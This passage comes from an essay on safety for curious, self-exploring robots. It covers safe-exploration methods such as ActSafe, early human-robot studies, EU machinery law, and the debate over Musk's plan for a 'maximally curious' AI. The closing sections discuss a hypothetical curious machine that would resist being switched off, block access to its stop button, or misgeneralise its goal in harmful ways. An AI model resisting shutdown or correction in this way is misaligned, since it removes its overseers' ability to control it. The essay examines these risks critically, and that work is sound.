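ActSafe, by As and colleagues, applies this reasoning to whole policies. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations. Its model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action, and any function that stays within a set multiple of that uncertainty from the prediction counts as a plausible description of the world. ActSafe computes each policy's highest expected total cost under any plausible description and keeps the policies for which this figure is within the budget d. From these, it runs the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states, then updates the model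 and recomputes the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and pursues the task reward within the same limits.

Curiosity helps here by reducing uncertainty, which allows the safe set to grow. The best policy for the task may lie outside the initial set, and a robot that pursued only its task reward could stay among the first few safe policies forever.

As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the engineer chooses, such as 95 per cent, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a safe starting policy, a known cost function, normally distributed noise, and dynamics smooth enough for a certain type of statistical model. In smooth dynamics, a small change in the action can change the result only by a limited amount. Contact fits this assumption poorly because its effects change abruptly. The proof still holds if the engineer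 allows for very abrupt changes, but the set of policies known to be safe then grows extremely slowly. The guarantee covers expected cost, so it permits some harmful episodes unless the budget is zero.

In two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke them, as did an existing curiosity method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

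The team also tested the method on simulated robots that navigate by camera, replacing the exact statistics with a small ensemble of world models. It broke the limits much less often than the other methods, and in three tasks with rare rewards it far outperformed a learner trained only on the task reward. An untrained network can't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, so every learner first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty. As and colleagues describe this as data that a robot could collect under supervision. At ten actions per second, the warm-up would take about five and a half hours, and nobody should be within reach of the arm until it is over. The models in the ensemble can also all make the same error, in which case the worst outcome they treat as plausible is milder than what could actually happen.

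### Giving the robot a purpose

A purpose supplied by the user could also reduce the risk by making objects more attractive than people. With the program by Cartoni and colleagues, for example, an arm occupied with blue cubes would spend less time exploring their owner's hand.

That benefit would be a by-product of focusing the robot's practice, and Cartoni's group did not include a person in the simulated scene. A moving hand would still increase the disagreement between predictors, which is part of the reward, and the reward includes no penalty for touching the hand. If the owner holds a blue cube, the purpose draws the arm towards them, so a purpose also needs a safety constraint.

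### Few trials with people

Few experiments have put a physical robot with an intrinsic reward among people, and those that did were designed to study learning. In one, an iCub asked a teacher to show it toys, but engineers had programmed all of its movements. Ahmed Qureshi and colleagues at Osaka University went further in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human–robot interaction in the real world* (2018). Their humanoid, Pepper, met people in uncontrolled surroundings and could wait, look at somebody, wave or offer a handshake. These actions were all polite, so the robot could not discover a rude one. Its reward came from a model that predicted the effects of its actions. On recorded test situations, it made more human-like choices than a robot rewarded directly for success.

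Nick Walker and colleagues asked in 2020 how people feel about a robot that leaves its task to investigate something. In three online surveys, 264 people watched such behaviour on video rather than in person. They saw it as curiosity but also thought the robot less competent. An explanation from the robot only partly made up for this.

None of these studies measured how often a robot touched, frightened or endangered anyone. PlayWorld's arm played the longest, in a controlled laboratory and partly overnight. The case for pessimistic exploration around people therefore rests on proofs and simulations. Measurements of pain and injury support force limits, but those measurements are unrelated to learning.

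### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) is one of the first product laws written with learning machines in mind. Its preamble mentions machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks, including those that may arise later as its behaviour changes in intended ways. They must also prevent dangerous contact and take account of the psychological stress of working with the machine, so the law covers a sudden movement towards a person's hand even if the robot doesn't touch it.

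Under the more specific rules for control systems in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, a machine whose behaviour evolves must not perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. Software that performs a safety function must also allow its decisions to be recorded. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, explains that this means storing data each time the software makes a decision.

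The first of these rules is awkward to apply to a robot designed to learn without predefined tasks. A manufacturer could describe the task broadly, as handling anything on a particular table, but would then have to assess the risk of everything that might end up on it.

Stricter checks apply when machine learning performs the safety function itself. Manufacturers must involve an outside assessment body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as the consultancy IBF Solutions quotes the category, and for machines with such systems built in. A curious arm with a fixed, conventional force limiter would avoid this requirement because only its policy learns. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety system, which is sensible engineering anyway. The meaning of "self-evolving" is still disputed, and a *Joint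 industry position* lists the interpretation of these categories among the industry's main concerns.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date, according to IBF Solutions. Some industry associations asked to postpone the provisions on self-evolving systems, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety, still gives the January date.

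The requirements for artificial intelligence will apply later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply to products directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP answers that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full and that the aim is to reorganise the AI rules, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

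The law exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which includes nearly all curious robots today. It also leaves most household appliances to other product laws, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose home robot counts as an appliance.

### Would a curious machine look after people?

All of these measures treat curiosity as something to limit. For machines far more capable than a robot arm, some people have proposed that curiosity itself would make them safe. Schmidhuber told The Hindu in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that intelligent machines would be fascinated by people as long as the machines did not understand life and civilisation. Elon Musk made curiosity the basis of his safety plan when he launched xAI in 2023. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more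 interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming in a morality because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

A machine that destroys something before understanding it loses whatever it could have learned, so one that plans far ahead has a reason, at least for a while, to avoid carelessly destroying anything complicated. This includes people, who keep producing new languages, music and science that a machine could not learn about from a single snapshot.

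Schmidhuber's own theory suggests that a curious robot will stay interested in people only until it understands them, because its reward falls to zero once its model stops improving. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that machines will lose interest in life once they understand it and will then find other machines like themselves more informative. He offers the reassurance that he expects them to move into space, where there is far more sunlight, and to have little to do with people. He compares this to the way people have no wish to exterminate frogs, despite being much cleverer. But he concedes that people have wiped out many species by accident. The lack of any wish to harm frogs has not protected them either, as around two fifths of amphibian species are now threatened with extinction, largely because people wanted the land for something else.

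The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. He argued that a curious machine might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half as a control group. It might also decide that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones.

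The fruit fly example supports both men. Laboratories keep tens of thousands of strains alive because researchers are interested in them, so curiosity can preserve a species. But it has done nothing for the welfare of any individual fly. If Musk's argument works, it shows that a curious machine would keep some people alive, but he needs to show that they would live well. Scientists treat human volunteers better than flies because they have values besides curiosity, which a purely curious machine would lack.

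Musk's comparison with Mars also sets too low a standard. People would be safe only if leaving them in place taught the machine more than any other use of the same land and energy. If a city offered one unit of learning a day and a particle accelerator on the same site offered three, a machine that maximised learning would build the accelerator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about a machine devoted to truth in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

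These replies assume an enormously powerful machine that pursues only curiosity. Alexander's prediction that it would scan everybody and then vaporise them is a guess about what would be efficient for such a machine, and he admits that the essay is overdramatic. He also thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, provided that it isn't the whole safety plan. So the replies leave open whether curiosity is dangerous in a machine that also has firm limits and cares about people for reasons other than curiosity.

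Alexander's other objection has the most evidence behind it. He doubts that anyone could train a machine to be curious in the intended sense, because many different goals produce the same curious behaviour during training. A machine whose goal was to know the position of every atom might explore jungles and distant moons, then empty the solar system because empty space is easier to know completely. The noisy-TV problem is a small version of the same fault. Researchers found it because they could read the reward formula and watch the learner. A fault would be harder to spot in a goal that a large network had picked up in training.

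He adds that people can tell an obedient machine to be curious and later tell it to stop, but a machine that values only curiosity has no reason to obey. It would even have a reason to resist being switched off, because that would end its learning. An arm bolted to a table can do little to resist, because its emergency stop works whatever action the policy selects. The machines that Musk and Schmidhuber have in mind might be able to prevent anyone from reaching the stop button.
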